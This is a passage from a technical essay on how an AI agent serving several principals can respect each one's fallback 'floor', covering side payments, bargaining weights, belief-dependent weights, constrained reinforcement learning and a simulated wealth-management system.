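If Ana and Ben would otherwise toss a coin between their favorite policies, P and R, Ana's floor is 7.5 and Ben's is 4.5. Ana can meet both floors by paying Ben anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5. If their fallbacks are 4 each, Ana can pay at most 5 under the upper limits, because no policy gives Ben more than 7.

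The upper limits are always compatible with the floors when people are dividing rooms, but the two can conflict in other problems. Suppose a new option is worth −1 to one principal and 1 to each of two others, and everyone's fallback is 0. The loser and either winner have a combined value of 0 under both options, so the upper limits allow each of these pairs at most 0. Since the floors guarantee each principal at least 0, all three must get exactly 0, even though the new option creates a surplus of 1. With floors alone, each winner could pay the loser 0.5 and keep 0.5. A designer who wants a rule that always works should therefore keep the floors and treat the upper limits as optional.

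### When payments fail

A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so one principal's loss from a payment may differ from the other's gain. Adding up utilities then no longer shows whether compensation is possible. Ana can still compensate Ben for P if the payment that raises his utility from 2 back to 4 lowers hers by no more than 8.

For some losses, no payment is large enough. If a patient loses a transplant because of a kidney exchange, a payment to the patient's hospital doesn't make up for it. In such cases the floor has to restrict the policy itself, as it does without payments.

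Principals may also have too little money. Endriss and colleagues note that their lemma assumes unlimited funds, which they consider questionable when the parties are dividing scarce resources. If Ana can pay only 1, P leaves Ben with 3. The agent can then follow P two thirds of the time and Q otherwise, with Ana paying 1 in either case, which gives (9.67, 4) and a total of 13.67. Each dollar Ana can pay, up to 2, raises the best total within the floors by 1/3. This is the shadow price of Ben's floor, because a dollar from Ana has the same effect on that total as lowering his floor by one unit.

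Principals can also misreport what they want. If Ben claims his fallback is 6, Ana has to pay at least 4 instead of 2. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma et al., 2024) uses payments that make honest reporting the best strategy. With equal weights, each principal pays the amount by which their presence reduces the others' total. Without Ana, the agent would follow R and Ben would get 7 instead of 2, so Ana pays 5.

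But that money goes to whoever runs the system, and Ben is left with 2. The mechanism guarantees only that nobody's expected utility is negative, which doesn't protect a fallback of 4. Giving Ben the 5 would give him an incentive to lie, because he could raise Ana's payment to 8 by claiming that R is worth 10 to him, and the agent would still follow P.

Finally, the agent may have no authority to move its principals' money, though the principals may be able to arrange payments themselves. An office assistant that schedules meetings for a team, for example, usually can't charge one member to compensate another. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) studies groups in which any member can veto a change from the default, and members can promise one another payments that depend on the decision. In one example, a change benefits one member by 8 and leaves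 three others worse off by a total of 4, so the first member pays them 4 and everyone accepts. Kavner proves that such groups always have a stable agreement that reaches the highest total and leaves nobody worse off.

Without vetoes, promises of payment can lower the total payoff. In an example from *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), two drivers head toward each other. If only the first driver swerves, she gets 1 and the second driver gets 2. If only the second swerves, he gets 0 and she gets 2. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if neither does. She can promise to pay him 20 if she swerves and he doesn't. Going straight is then better for her whatever he does, so he has to swerve, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

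Geffner and colleagues suggest limiting promises to small steps and letting either party end the process after each one. They prove that, apart from some special cases, the parties can then reach any division of the highest total that makes everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. But they might not reach one, since they may still disagree about how to divide the gain.

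## Can the weights be settled once and then kept?

The Nash solution gives Ana and Ben weights of 2/7 and 5/7, but only for their current policies and fallbacks. If either changes, the implied weights may change too, so an agent that keeps applying the Nash solution may count a unit for Ben as 2.5 units for Ana today and as a different number tomorrow. Bargaining once and keeping the resulting weights would be simpler. Whether that is wise depends on how bad it is for an agent's choices to vary with its options, and on how much the principals can foresee.

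### How floors conflict with expected utility theory

The case for fixed weights comes from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is different from Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when both options carry the same chance of being replaced by a third outcome. For example, if you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water.

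An agent that respects floors can violate this axiom. If Ana and Ben's agent has to choose between Q and R, it follows Q, because R gives Ana only 3. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the agent must follow P, and the agent must choose in advance between Q and R in case it doesn't have to. Planning to follow Q gives expected utilities of (10, 3.5), which puts Ben below his floor. Planning to follow R gives (7.5, 4.5), which meets both floors. Introducing an even chance of P therefore switches the agent's preference from Q to R.

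A trader could exploit this. The agent starts with the plan to follow Q, and the trader offers to change the plan to R for a small fee. The agent pays, because the new plan meets both floors. The coin then lands so that the agent is free to choose, and the trader offers to change R back to Q for another fee. If the agent considers only the choice in front of it, it pays again, and has then paid two fees to end up with its original plan.

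Independence also implies that a lottery can't be better than every outcome it might produce. Philipp Peitler uses this in *Rational Bargaining* to argue that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is rational. In his example, an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, and both solutions require a coin toss. To an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility, the coin toss is worth the average of the two allocations, so it can't be better than both. Such an arbitrator might toss a coin if indifferent between the two people, but the two solutions don't allow giving the item to either person without a toss.

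The Nash lottery for Ana and Ben has the same problem. If it lands on Q, the product of their gains is 4, compared with 4.225 for the lottery. An agent that recalculated at that point would want to draw again, and would give up about 0.05 of each principal's utility to do so.

### Peitler's case for relative utilitarianism

Peitler recommends the relative utilitarian solution, which maximizes the sum of the scaled gains. For Ana and Ben, this means choosing Q without a lottery.

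His argument relies on two axioms that follow from expected utility theory. Under "no benefit of randomization", an outcome that is best when lotteries are forbidden must still be among the best when they are allowed. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Without lotteries it is Q, the only policy that meets both floors, but with lotteries it is the mixture of 85 percent Q and 15 percent R instead. Under the other axiom, convexity, if two outcomes are both best, so is every lottery between them.

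Peitler adds efficiency, scale invariance, a weaker form of symmetry and a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the last of these, removing an unchosen option mustn't affect the choice as long as everyone's largest gain stays the same. For two principals, the proof is short:

1. Measure each principal's gain as a fraction of their largest gain. Start with a problem in which lotteries are forbidden and the only efficient outcomes are (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1).
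2. These outcomes are mirror images, so by efficiency and symmetry both are best.
3. Now allow lotteries. Both outcomes are still best, and by convexity so is every lottery between them. All of these total 1 + *x*, and no other outcome totals as much.
4. Any other problem whose highest total is 1 + *x* fits inside this one. Removing the outcomes it lacks doesn't change anyone's largest gain, so its best outcomes are the ones that total 1 + *x*.

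The solution therefore always maximizes the total of the scaled gains, but it permits very unequal results. If two people divide a dollar and each values every cent equally, all divisions have the same total, so giving one of them the whole dollar is as good as splitting it. Peitler replies that fairness means giving people equal consideration, which doesn't require equal outcomes. He points out that the American Arbitration Association reports clear decisions for one party in over 94.5 percent of its cases.

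He also thinks people like coin tosses for reasons that don't conflict with expected utility theory. They may value an open procedure for its own sake. A coin is an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favoring a friend. To set these reasons aside, he suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret.

This is fairly persuasive when the arbitrator's decision is binding, but less so when people can refuse it. Suppose two people would each have a 40 percent chance of getting the item if they fought over it. Giving it to either outright leaves the other worse off than fighting would. A lottery that gives each at least a 40 percent chance leaves neither worse off, even if the coin is secret and the arbitrator unbiased.

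Relative utilitarianism handles this case only because Peitler excludes outcomes below the fallbacks from the start. This rules out both direct allocations but not the lottery. The agent still chooses the lottery instead of any outcome the lottery could produce, but it does so because his framework limits what it may do, so the choice doesn't count against its preferences.

### Bargaining once over whole policies

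We can also answer the objection by having the principals bargain only at the start. A policy covers every situation the agent might meet, so the principals can bargain over entire policies, and the designer can work out the weights that the agreed policy implies. From then on, the agent maximizes the sum with those weights. The bargain itself may call for a lottery, but the agent's later choices all satisfy independence.

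Settling many decisions together can be much better than bargaining over each one. Suppose two principals get nothing if they disagree. In one decision, the agent can give either 9 to the first principal or 1 to the second. In another, it can give either 1 to the first or 9 to the second. If the agent applies the Nash solution to each decision separately, it tosses a coin both times, and each principal expects 5 in total. If it applies the Nash solution to both decisions together, each principal gets their way on the decision they care more about and receives 9. Equal weights lead to the same result without further bargaining.

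Ana and Ben's weights are less reliable. In whole numbers they are 2 and 5, which makes Q and R tie, so the agent may follow R every time and leave Ana with 3 unless the designer also writes the agreed lottery into the policy. New options are harder to guard against. Suppose the agent later gains a new policy, S, worth 20 to Ana and 3 to Ben.

| | Ana | Ben | 2 × Ana + 5 × Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
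| P | 12 | 2 | 34 |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 41 |
| R | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| S | 20 | 3 | 55 |

The agent follows S, which puts Ben below his fallback of 4, though S could have benefited both principals. If they bargained again, the Nash solution would have the agent follow S about 40 percent of the time and R otherwise, giving about (9.88, 5.38), compared with (7.25, 5.3) before S was available. Q is no longer efficient. The safe range has shrunk to a single ratio, where Ben's weight is 4.25 times Ana's and R ties with S.

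We can think of the weights as converting Ana's and Ben's gains into a common, imaginary unit. In the original Nash solution, Ana's gain of 3.25 is worth 2 × 3.25 = 6.5 units and Ben's gain of 1.3 is worth 5 × 1.3 = 6.5, so no transfer is needed to make them equal. With the same weights, S gives Ana a gain worth 32 units and Ben a loss worth 5. To share the surplus equally, Ana would have to transfer 18.5 units to Ben, which she can't do because the unit is imaginary. The weights were right for small changes to the original agreement, but S is a very large change.

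The weights work better if Ana and Ben know from the start that S might become available. Suppose they give it a 10 percent chance and apply the Nash solution to whole policies. The weights are still 2 and 5, and the agent still follows S if it can. But if S doesn't become available, the agent follows R about 36 percent of the time, up from 15 percent. Overall, Ana expects 7.6 and Ben expects 5.44. If they bargained only after learning whether S was available, they would expect about 7.51 and 5.31.

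Ben still gets 3 whenever S appears. He accepts that risk because he does better in the much more likely case where S doesn't appear. If S comes as a surprise, he suffers the same loss without having gained anything in exchange. The weights and the agent's action are the same in both cases, so the weighted sum is the same whether Ben agreed to the risk or nobody discussed it with him.

A designer might try to allow for surprises by basing the utility scales on a wider set of options. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) derives two versions of relative utilitarianism. One scales each person's utility to the options currently available. The other scales it to all possible alternatives, available or not, so its weights stay the same when the available options change.

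They illustrate the benefit of the wider scale with five kindergarten children. Four of them would get 1,001 toys each under option *x* and 1,000 under option *y*. The fifth has a fatal illness that only *y* would cure. If we scale each child's utilities using only these two options, *x* wins by four to one. If we also include alternatives in which one of the other children dies, one extra toy counts for almost nothing and *y* wins.

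If the scales include S from the start, Ana's runs from 3 to 20 and Ben's from 2 to 7, so his weight is 3.4 times hers. Before S is available, these weights select R, which gives Ana 3, below her floor. Once S is available, the same weights select S, which gives Ben 3, below his floor.

When Peitler and Schlag apply their approach to bargaining, they protect each party's fallback by limiting the menu to outcomes that are better for everyone than disagreement, rather than by relying on the wider scale. They then scale utilities to that menu, so the weights again change with the options. They defend this with Amartya Sen's example of a diner who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two.

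### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, who has written a series of essays on the subject, resolves the conflict by giving up the independence axiom. *unpacking geometric rationality* restates his theory step by step, treating a group as a single agent and generalizing the Nash solution with unequal bargaining power into a theory of rational choice.

The main example is a married couple deciding where to live. He prefers Boston and she prefers Atlanta, and between those two they would choose Boston. Then they learn they might be able to move to San Francisco, which suits him even better than Boston. They now plan to move to Atlanta if they can't move to San Francisco, because he already has a chance at the city that suits him best. This plan violates independence in the same way as the agent's plan to follow R because Ana might get P.

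If San Francisco falls through, a trader could offer to let them switch to Boston for a fee. They decline, because Atlanta was part of a plan that, as a whole, was fair to both of them. *unpacking geometric rationality* points out that the agent therefore has to keep track of the plan it is carrying out, since treating each decision in isolation would leave it open to exploitation. I think this largely answers the worry about the trader. An agent that violates independence has to remember and keep its commitments, but an agent that bargains once over whole policies must do that anyway. With shared beliefs and no ties, both approaches lead to the same behavior as long as the principals foresaw all the options.

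The agent still has to remove outcomes below the fallbacks before it compares products, and *unpacking geometric rationality* says this extra step may not work for every kind of problem. Discovering a new option can also reverse the agent's preference between two old ones. The agent could avoid this only by knowing all its options in advance or letting its choices depend on its history, and the post leaves open whether either is practical.

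*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* suggests that economies may be large systems that already work this way. (A VNM-agent is one that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.) Someone who cares a lot about a possible event may spend money preparing for it, and then has less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of that event therefore changes what the economy produces even when the event doesn't happen. Economies can still become more capable over time, though.

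*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) moves even further from fixed weights. It studies solutions that multiply the principals' scaled utilities but calculate separate weights for each outcome, so the choice can respond to shifts in bargaining power. If the principals can pay each other, much of the dispute disappears, because the agent can maximize the total and let them settle fairness through payments. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* favors this approach.

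### When the principals make different predictions

Even principals who foresee every option may disagree about how likely each one is. In Critch and Russell's cake example, Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green, so each expects a utility of 27 if the agent gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green.

Fixed weights can't produce this policy. The color doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake, so an agent with fixed weights ignores the color except when options tie.

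| Alice's weight | What the agent does | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and the agent could choose between them based on the color. But Alice then gets at most half the cake, so she can't expect more than 20. If her weight is 2/3, Bob likewise can't expect more than 20.

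Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent has to change the weights as it learns. At each step, it must maximize

*w*₁ × *p*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. *p*₁ is the probability that the first principal's beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed so far, taking the agent's actions as given, and *E*₁ is the utility that principal would now expect. *p*₂ and *E*₂ are the same quantities for the second principal. If the principals have the same beliefs, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal and the relative weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

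A red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. If they started with equal weights, Alice now has 90 percent of the total, which is above 2/3, so the agent gives her the cake. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same policy.

The proof treats the weights as probabilities. In an imaginary setup, a hidden coin decides which of two worlds the agent is in. In Alice's world, her beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, and in Bob's world the same is true of him. Each world's probability is that principal's weight. By Critch and Russell's mixture lemma, which restates the polytope lemma in these terms, a policy is efficient exactly when it maximizes expected utility in this setup for some pair of weights. As the agent makes observations, it updates the probability of each world by Bayes' rule, and those probabilities are the new weights.

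The shifts can become extreme. If the agent divides a cake every day and both principals think each day's color is independent of the others, three red cakes in a row make Alice's weight 729 times Bob's. Bob agreed to this because he thought such a run had only a 1 in 1,000 chance. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* stresses that the shift follows from efficiency and isn't an extra assumption about who deserves more. The agent's policy isn't yet efficient as long as both principals would welcome another bet that the agent could settle.

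I would be careful about taking "efficient" to mean "good for both" here, because Alice and Bob can't both be right. Giving one of them the whole cake produces 30 units in total, while splitting it produces 40. If the two colors are equally likely, each gets an average of 15 from the bet. If their fallbacks were 18, both would wrongly be confident that the bet met their floors.

The theorem also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she should take his opinion into account. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for his information, but leaves the terms of that trade to later work.

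### When a principal can leave

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from the agreement and may want to back out. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the agent has settled the bets.

When the parties can leave at any time, their relative weights stay constant until someone would do better by leaving, and that person's weight then rises just enough to make staying worthwhile. This rule holds in Thomas and Worrall's study of wage contracts and in Kocherlakota's study of two people who share the risk in their incomes. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall later applied it to village households.

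In a two-period version of the earlier example with a curved edge, the weights start out equal. In each period, when Ana gains *g* over her fallback, Ben can gain at most 3 − *g*²/8 over his. The table shows what happens if Ben receives an outside offer, with all his gains measured from his usual fallback.

| | Gains in period 1 (Ana, Ben) | Gains in period 2 (Ana, Ben) | Ben's weight as a multiple of Ana's |
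|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 1 in both periods |
| Offer in period 2, worth a gain of 2 | 4, 1 | 2.83, 2 | 1, then 1.41 |
| Offer in period 1, worth a gain of 3 over both periods | 3.46, 1.5 | 3.46, 1.5 | 1.15 in both periods |

If the offer comes in period 2, the agent keeps equal weights until then and raises Ben's weight only as far as it has to. If the offer comes in period 1 and Ben can't take it up later, the agent has to make his total gain at least 3. Giving him 2 in period 1 and going back to 1 in period 2 would leave Ana with a total gain of 6.83. Giving him 1.5 in each period leaves her with 6.93, because on a curved edge one large concession reduces her gain by more than two small ones that add up to the same amount. The agent therefore keeps Ben's weight raised in period 2, even though the offer has expired.

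This is also why the agent can't recalculate the weights from the current fallbacks. If it went back to equal weights in period 2, Ben would gain 1 instead of 1.5, for a total of 2.5. If he expected this, he would take the offer in period 1. The agent has to remember the latest weights, but in this example it doesn't need to remember the offer that caused them to change. If an offer in period 2 would give Ben a gain of more than 3, the agent can't match it by changing the weights without putting Ana below her own fallback, so Ben leaves.

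When the surprise option S appears, the rule raises Ben's weight from 2.5 to 4.25 times Ana's, the point at which R and S tie. The agent then follows S three quarters of the time and R otherwise, which gives (15.75, 4). Ben no longer falls below his fallback, but he loses his entire gain above it. He expected 5.3 before S appeared, and a new bargain would have given him 5.38. A principal who wants to keep such gains needs a higher floor or the right to renegotiate when new options appear.

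Evidence and floors can also move the weights in opposite directions. Suppose Alice and Bob can each leave after seeing the cake and get a guaranteed 10. Without floors, a red cake would make Alice's weight nine times Bob's and leave him with nothing. Bob's floor brings the ratio back to 2 to 1, where giving Alice the whole cake ties with splitting it. The agent chooses each option with probability one half, so Alice expects 25 and Bob expects 10.

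Before they see the cake, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from an even split. If the colors are in fact equally likely, each averages 17.5, compared with 15 under the full bet, so the right to leave also limits how much they lose by being wrong. If each could insist on half the cake, they couldn't bet on its color at all.

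## How are floors enforced in trained and deployed AI systems?

Ana and Ben's agent has only three policies, so a designer can work out the best lottery by hand. A language model or a robot has too many possible policies to list. It usually learns one through reinforcement learning, in which a training program changes the system's behavior step by step to raise a numerical reward. The designer then has to build the floors into the training or into a check on what the trained system proposes.

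### Training with one multiplier per floor

Constrained reinforcement learning can give the system a separate reward for each principal and require each average reward to reach a threshold. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the usual method. Each floor gets a multiplier, the same price for falling short that appears in the Lagrangian. The training program finds the policy with the highest weighted reward at the current multipliers, measures how each principal does under it, and then updates every multiplier:

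new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + *η* × (floor − measured average reward)).

The number *η* is the step size. A multiplier rises while its principal is below the floor and falls while the principal is above it, but never below zero.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and multipliers of zero, and *η* is 0.1. Ana stays above her floor throughout, so only Ben's multiplier changes. P has the highest weighted reward when that multiplier is below 1/3, and Q does when it is between 1/3 and 3/2.

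| Step | Ben's multiplier | Policy | Ben's utility | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | P | 2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | P | 2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Q | 5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | P | 2 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Q | 5 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.4 | Q | 5 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | P | 2 | +0.2 |

From step 4 on, the agent repeats the sequence P, Q, Q, so it follows P a third of the time, which matches the best lottery within the floors. Ben's multiplier always equals 0.1 times his accumulated shortfall. The multiplier never exceeds 0.5, so the accumulated shortfall never exceeds 5 units, and his average shortfall per step falls from 0.1 after 30 steps to 0.01 after 300.

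If the step size *η* is 1, Ben's multiplier jumps from 0 to 2 after the first step, and the agent overshoots to R. The multiplier then falls back to 0, and the agent returns to P. Alternating between P and R gives the same average result as the earlier coin toss between them, a total of 12 instead of 13.33. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the loss from this overshooting is at most proportional to the step size.

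### Why the last policy can breach a floor

Developers normally deploy the last policy that training produces, not the whole sequence. If Ana and Ben's run stops at step 7, they get P, and Ben is 2 below his floor. Training for longer doesn't help, because no multiplier makes the lottery the unique best policy and the run never converges.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show the same thing in a problem with two options. One option earns a reward of 1 and contributes nothing to the requirement, while the other earns no reward and contributes 1. The requirement is 0.7, so the agent should choose the first option 30 percent of the time. Over 1,000 updates, a standard multiplier method kept oscillating around that policy.

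Averaging the policies fixes this. The agent picks one of the stored policies at random at the start and follows it. Ben's expected utility is then his average over the run, which approaches 4. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that its method needs this averaging because it never converges on some problems without it.

This is awkward for large systems because the developer has to store every policy from the run, and averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't average their behavior. Lu and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers only the random draw, so the policy the agent ends up following may breach a constraint badly.

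Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a single policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and keep updating the multipliers after training, while the agent works. In their test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. For Ana and Ben, the agent would choose P once and Q twice in every three decisions. Ben's long-run average would then reach 4 with certainty, whereas a single draw at the start gives him 4 only in expectation. But this works only if the decision recurs and somebody keeps measuring how well Ben is doing.

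Adding a small bonus for randomness can also make the training settle on one policy. Lu and colleagues base this bonus on the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Each multiplier then has a single best policy, and a small change in the multiplier changes that policy only slightly. For Ana and Ben, with a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy and a step size of 0.05, Ben's multiplier settles at about 0.356 within six steps, and the agent then follows P a third of the time. However, the bonus also makes the agent slightly random where randomness has no use.

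*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Multipliers overshoot because they keep rising until the floor holds, even if the policy is already improving fast. The paper's "optimistic" update therefore extrapolates, replacing the latest shortfall with twice the latest shortfall minus the previous one. If Ben's shortfall has just dropped from 2 to 1, the update treats it as 0 and leaves his multiplier unchanged.

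Li and colleagues tested this on a model with about 7 billion parameters, maximizing a helpfulness score while requiring a safety score to meet a threshold. The optimistic version met the threshold and scored higher on both measures than the standard method. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment doesn't show how much the change would help in a carefully tuned run.

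### Steps that harm nobody

Training on a fixed weighted reward doesn't enforce any floors, so an agent that weights its principals equally and starts at Q moves step by step to P.

A stricter family of methods looks for a direction that improves every objective at once and stops when it can't find one. If the agent starts at the fallbacks and no step harms anyone, the final policy meets the floors. But this rule forbids much more than the floors do, because each gain a principal makes becomes that principal's new minimum. An agent that starts at Q can't move to the lottery between P and Q, because Ben would drop from 5 to 4.

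The rule also does not protect a principal who starts below the fallback. Suppose training starts at R, where Ana has 3 and Ben has 7. Any improvement for Ana would leave Ben worse off, so the agent stays at R and Ana remains below her floor. A floor on the finished policy would allow the move to Q, since Ben would still have 5.

In neural networks, strict no-harm steps can also get stuck at bad policies. When the agent can use any lottery, every inefficient policy has a direction that is better for everyone. A network changes only through small adjustments to its parameters, and the route to a better policy may lead through worse ones. Suppose training can take Ana and Ben only through these three stages:

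| Stage | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Under a no-harm rule, the agent stops at stage 1 because stage 2 is worse for Ben. With equal weights, it also stops there because the total falls at stage 2. Yet stage 3 is much better for both principals, and a floor that applies only to the finished policy allows it. In a simulation, no real person gets the 3.6, so the dip harms no one. But if the agent learns while serving the real Ben, he is below his fallback until it reaches stage 3, and he may reasonably insist on a floor for every policy the agent tries.

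### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, April 2026) proposed Pareto-Lenient Consensus, a way through such dips for language models. It treats each training objective as a player in a cooperative game. For each word the model generates, the method estimates whether that word helps or harms each objective. If the word harms one objective while the others gain on balance, the method discounts the harm, with a larger discount when the others gain more. In the table, Ana's gain of 1 between stages 1 and 2 can outweigh Ben's discounted loss of 1.2, so training continues to stage 3.

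The discount is supposed to fade as the other objectives run out of gains. Tan and colleagues prove that training then settles at a point where letting one objective slip no longer helps the rest much. The proof assumes that the estimated gains and losses become less variable near that point. They note that the discount could stay active for a long time in noisy training, and suggest reducing it on a schedule.

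In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to be helpful and harmless, giving both objectives equal weight. Another language model scored its answers.

| Method | How it combines objectives | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Averages the parameters of separately trained models | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |
| Rewards in Context | Puts the desired reward levels in the prompt | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
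| Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization | Seeks steps that improve every objective | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | Discounts some losses | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

The difference between the last two rows fits the claim that strict steps stall, although the methods also differ in other ways. An experiment that removed only the discount gives more direct evidence, because training then leveled off at clearly lower rewards.

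The method is also sensitive to a setting that controls how sharply the discount applies, and this setting can act like a hidden weight. In a test that balanced humor against helpfulness, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the humor score from 0.97 to 1.69 and lowered the helpfulness score from 1.71 to 0.83.

Pareto-Lenient Consensus does not guarantee a floor. Suppose Ana and Ben's agent can follow only P or Q, and it discounts losses so steeply that it ignores one principal's loss entirely whenever the other gains. With equal weights, the paper's formula then counts only Ana's gain when the agent tries P and only Ben's when it tries Q. The pressures toward P and Q balance when the agent follows P four sevenths of the time, which gives Ana about 10.29 and Ben about 3.29. Ben's loss, which was meant to be temporary, is then permanent and leaves him below his fallback.

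### Objectives are not people

Helpfulness, harmlessness and humor are qualities of an answer, and a floor on one of them sets a minimum for an average score. The average can meet that minimum even when a particular person is worse off. If Ana and Ben both use the agent and its helpfulness score is their average utility, P scores 7, above the fallback average of 4, even though Ben is worse off under P than under the fallback.

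*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead sets floors for individual people, using several baselines. One requires that nobody be worse off than under a model that behaves at random, which is usually a weak guarantee. Another limits each person's loss to a set fraction of the most they could have gained. The most demanding sets everyone's floor at the highest level that all of them can reach together. For Ana and Ben, only the equal-gain outcome of about (5.86, 5.86) meets this floor.

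When data on individuals are too sparse, a designer can protect groups instead. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measures each group's welfare against the best lottery available for that group. It contrasts this with an earlier method that minimizes the largest training error of any group. A small training error means that the system predicts a group's preferences well, but it doesn't guarantee that the system serves the group well.

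### Floors in a simulated wealth manager

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz and co-authors, October 2026) proposes separate floors for the client and the manager, enforced without training. An AI system recommends a portfolio and a level of service, and separate software calculates what each combination is worth to each party. The software removes combinations that break legal or mandate requirements or leave either party worse off than under the reference service. The system then chooses the remaining combination with the highest weighted sum, and a final check repeats the tests before the recommendation goes out.

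Both parties have floors, so the manager's floor can cost the client something. The proposal splits the client's total concession into two parts:

- **The part due to floors** is the client's value under the best permitted combination for the client, minus the client's value under the best one that also meets both floors.
- **The part due to weights** is the client's value under that second combination, minus the client's value under the one the system selects.

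If Ana is the client and Ben is the manager, Ana's best policy is worth 12 to her. The best lottery for her that meets the floors is worth 9.33, so the floors lower her value by 2.67. If her weight is 0.4, the agent follows Q, which is worth 8 to her, so the weights lower her value by another 1.33.

Reporting only the part of a loss that is due to the weights can mislead a reviewer. In one small constructed example, the options are one worth 1 to the client and 1/4 to the manager, and a reference service worth 3/4 to the client and 1/2 to the manager. The manager's floor rules out the first option, so the client loses 1/4, and none of that loss is due to the weights. If the first option had been the reference service, the client would have lost nothing.

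Kurz and colleagues simulated four clients, each with an original and a corrected set of debts, for eight decision states in total. The reference service held cash for a 0.4 percent fee. Every combination that met the other requirements was already better for both parties than the reference service, so the floors ruled out nothing and the entire concession came from the weights. The amounts were the same in both states of each client.

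| Client's situation | Client's weight | Client euros that one manager euro counts for | Client's concession (euros) | Manager's gain (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a business | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Retirement | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1,190 | 3,062 |
| Debt in a foreign currency | 0.85 | 1.76 | 2,264 | 10,381 |
| Concentrated holdings | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1,178 | 6,656 |

In six of the eight states, the system recommended the same portfolio as the client's best option but with a more expensive level of service. Floors based on a low-value reference service easily allowed this. They also did not detect a wrong weight. When the researchers gave the system a client weight of 0.35 instead of the agreed weight, four of the eight choices changed, and all four still passed every check.

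The system made its choices using data from December 2021, and the forecasts put both parties at or above their floors. The researchers then replaced the forecast exchange rates and interest rates with the actual 2022 figures, but kept their invented growth scenarios. Compared with the reference service, the clients ended up 77,967 euros worse off on average, while the manager earned 8,816 euros more. The yield on five-year government bonds had risen from about −0.48 percent to 2.45 percent, nearly twice the rise in the worst forecast scenario. The reference service benefited because it held cash.

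All eight states faced the same unusual year, so this is one forecasting failure rather than eight. The clients bore all of the error, because the manager's income depended on fees and staff costs, not on the market. Like the guarantees in *Fiduciary Bandits*, these floors protected people only relative to the system's estimates at the time of the decision.

### Errors in the estimates and the price of a margin

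The best lottery for Ana and Ben leaves Ben exactly at his floor, so any overestimate of his utility causes a breach. If P is really worth 1 to him instead of 2, his expected utility is 3.67, which is below his floor. Underestimating his fallback also causes a breach.

A designer can guard against this by aiming above the floor. Each unit of margin above Ben's floor lowers the weighted sum by the floor's shadow price, which is 1/3 up to a margin of 1 and 3/2 beyond that. A margin of 0.5 therefore lowers the sum by about 0.17 and would keep Ben at 4.33 even if P were worth only 1 to him. If Ana and Ben get equal margins, no lottery can raise that margin above about 1.86.

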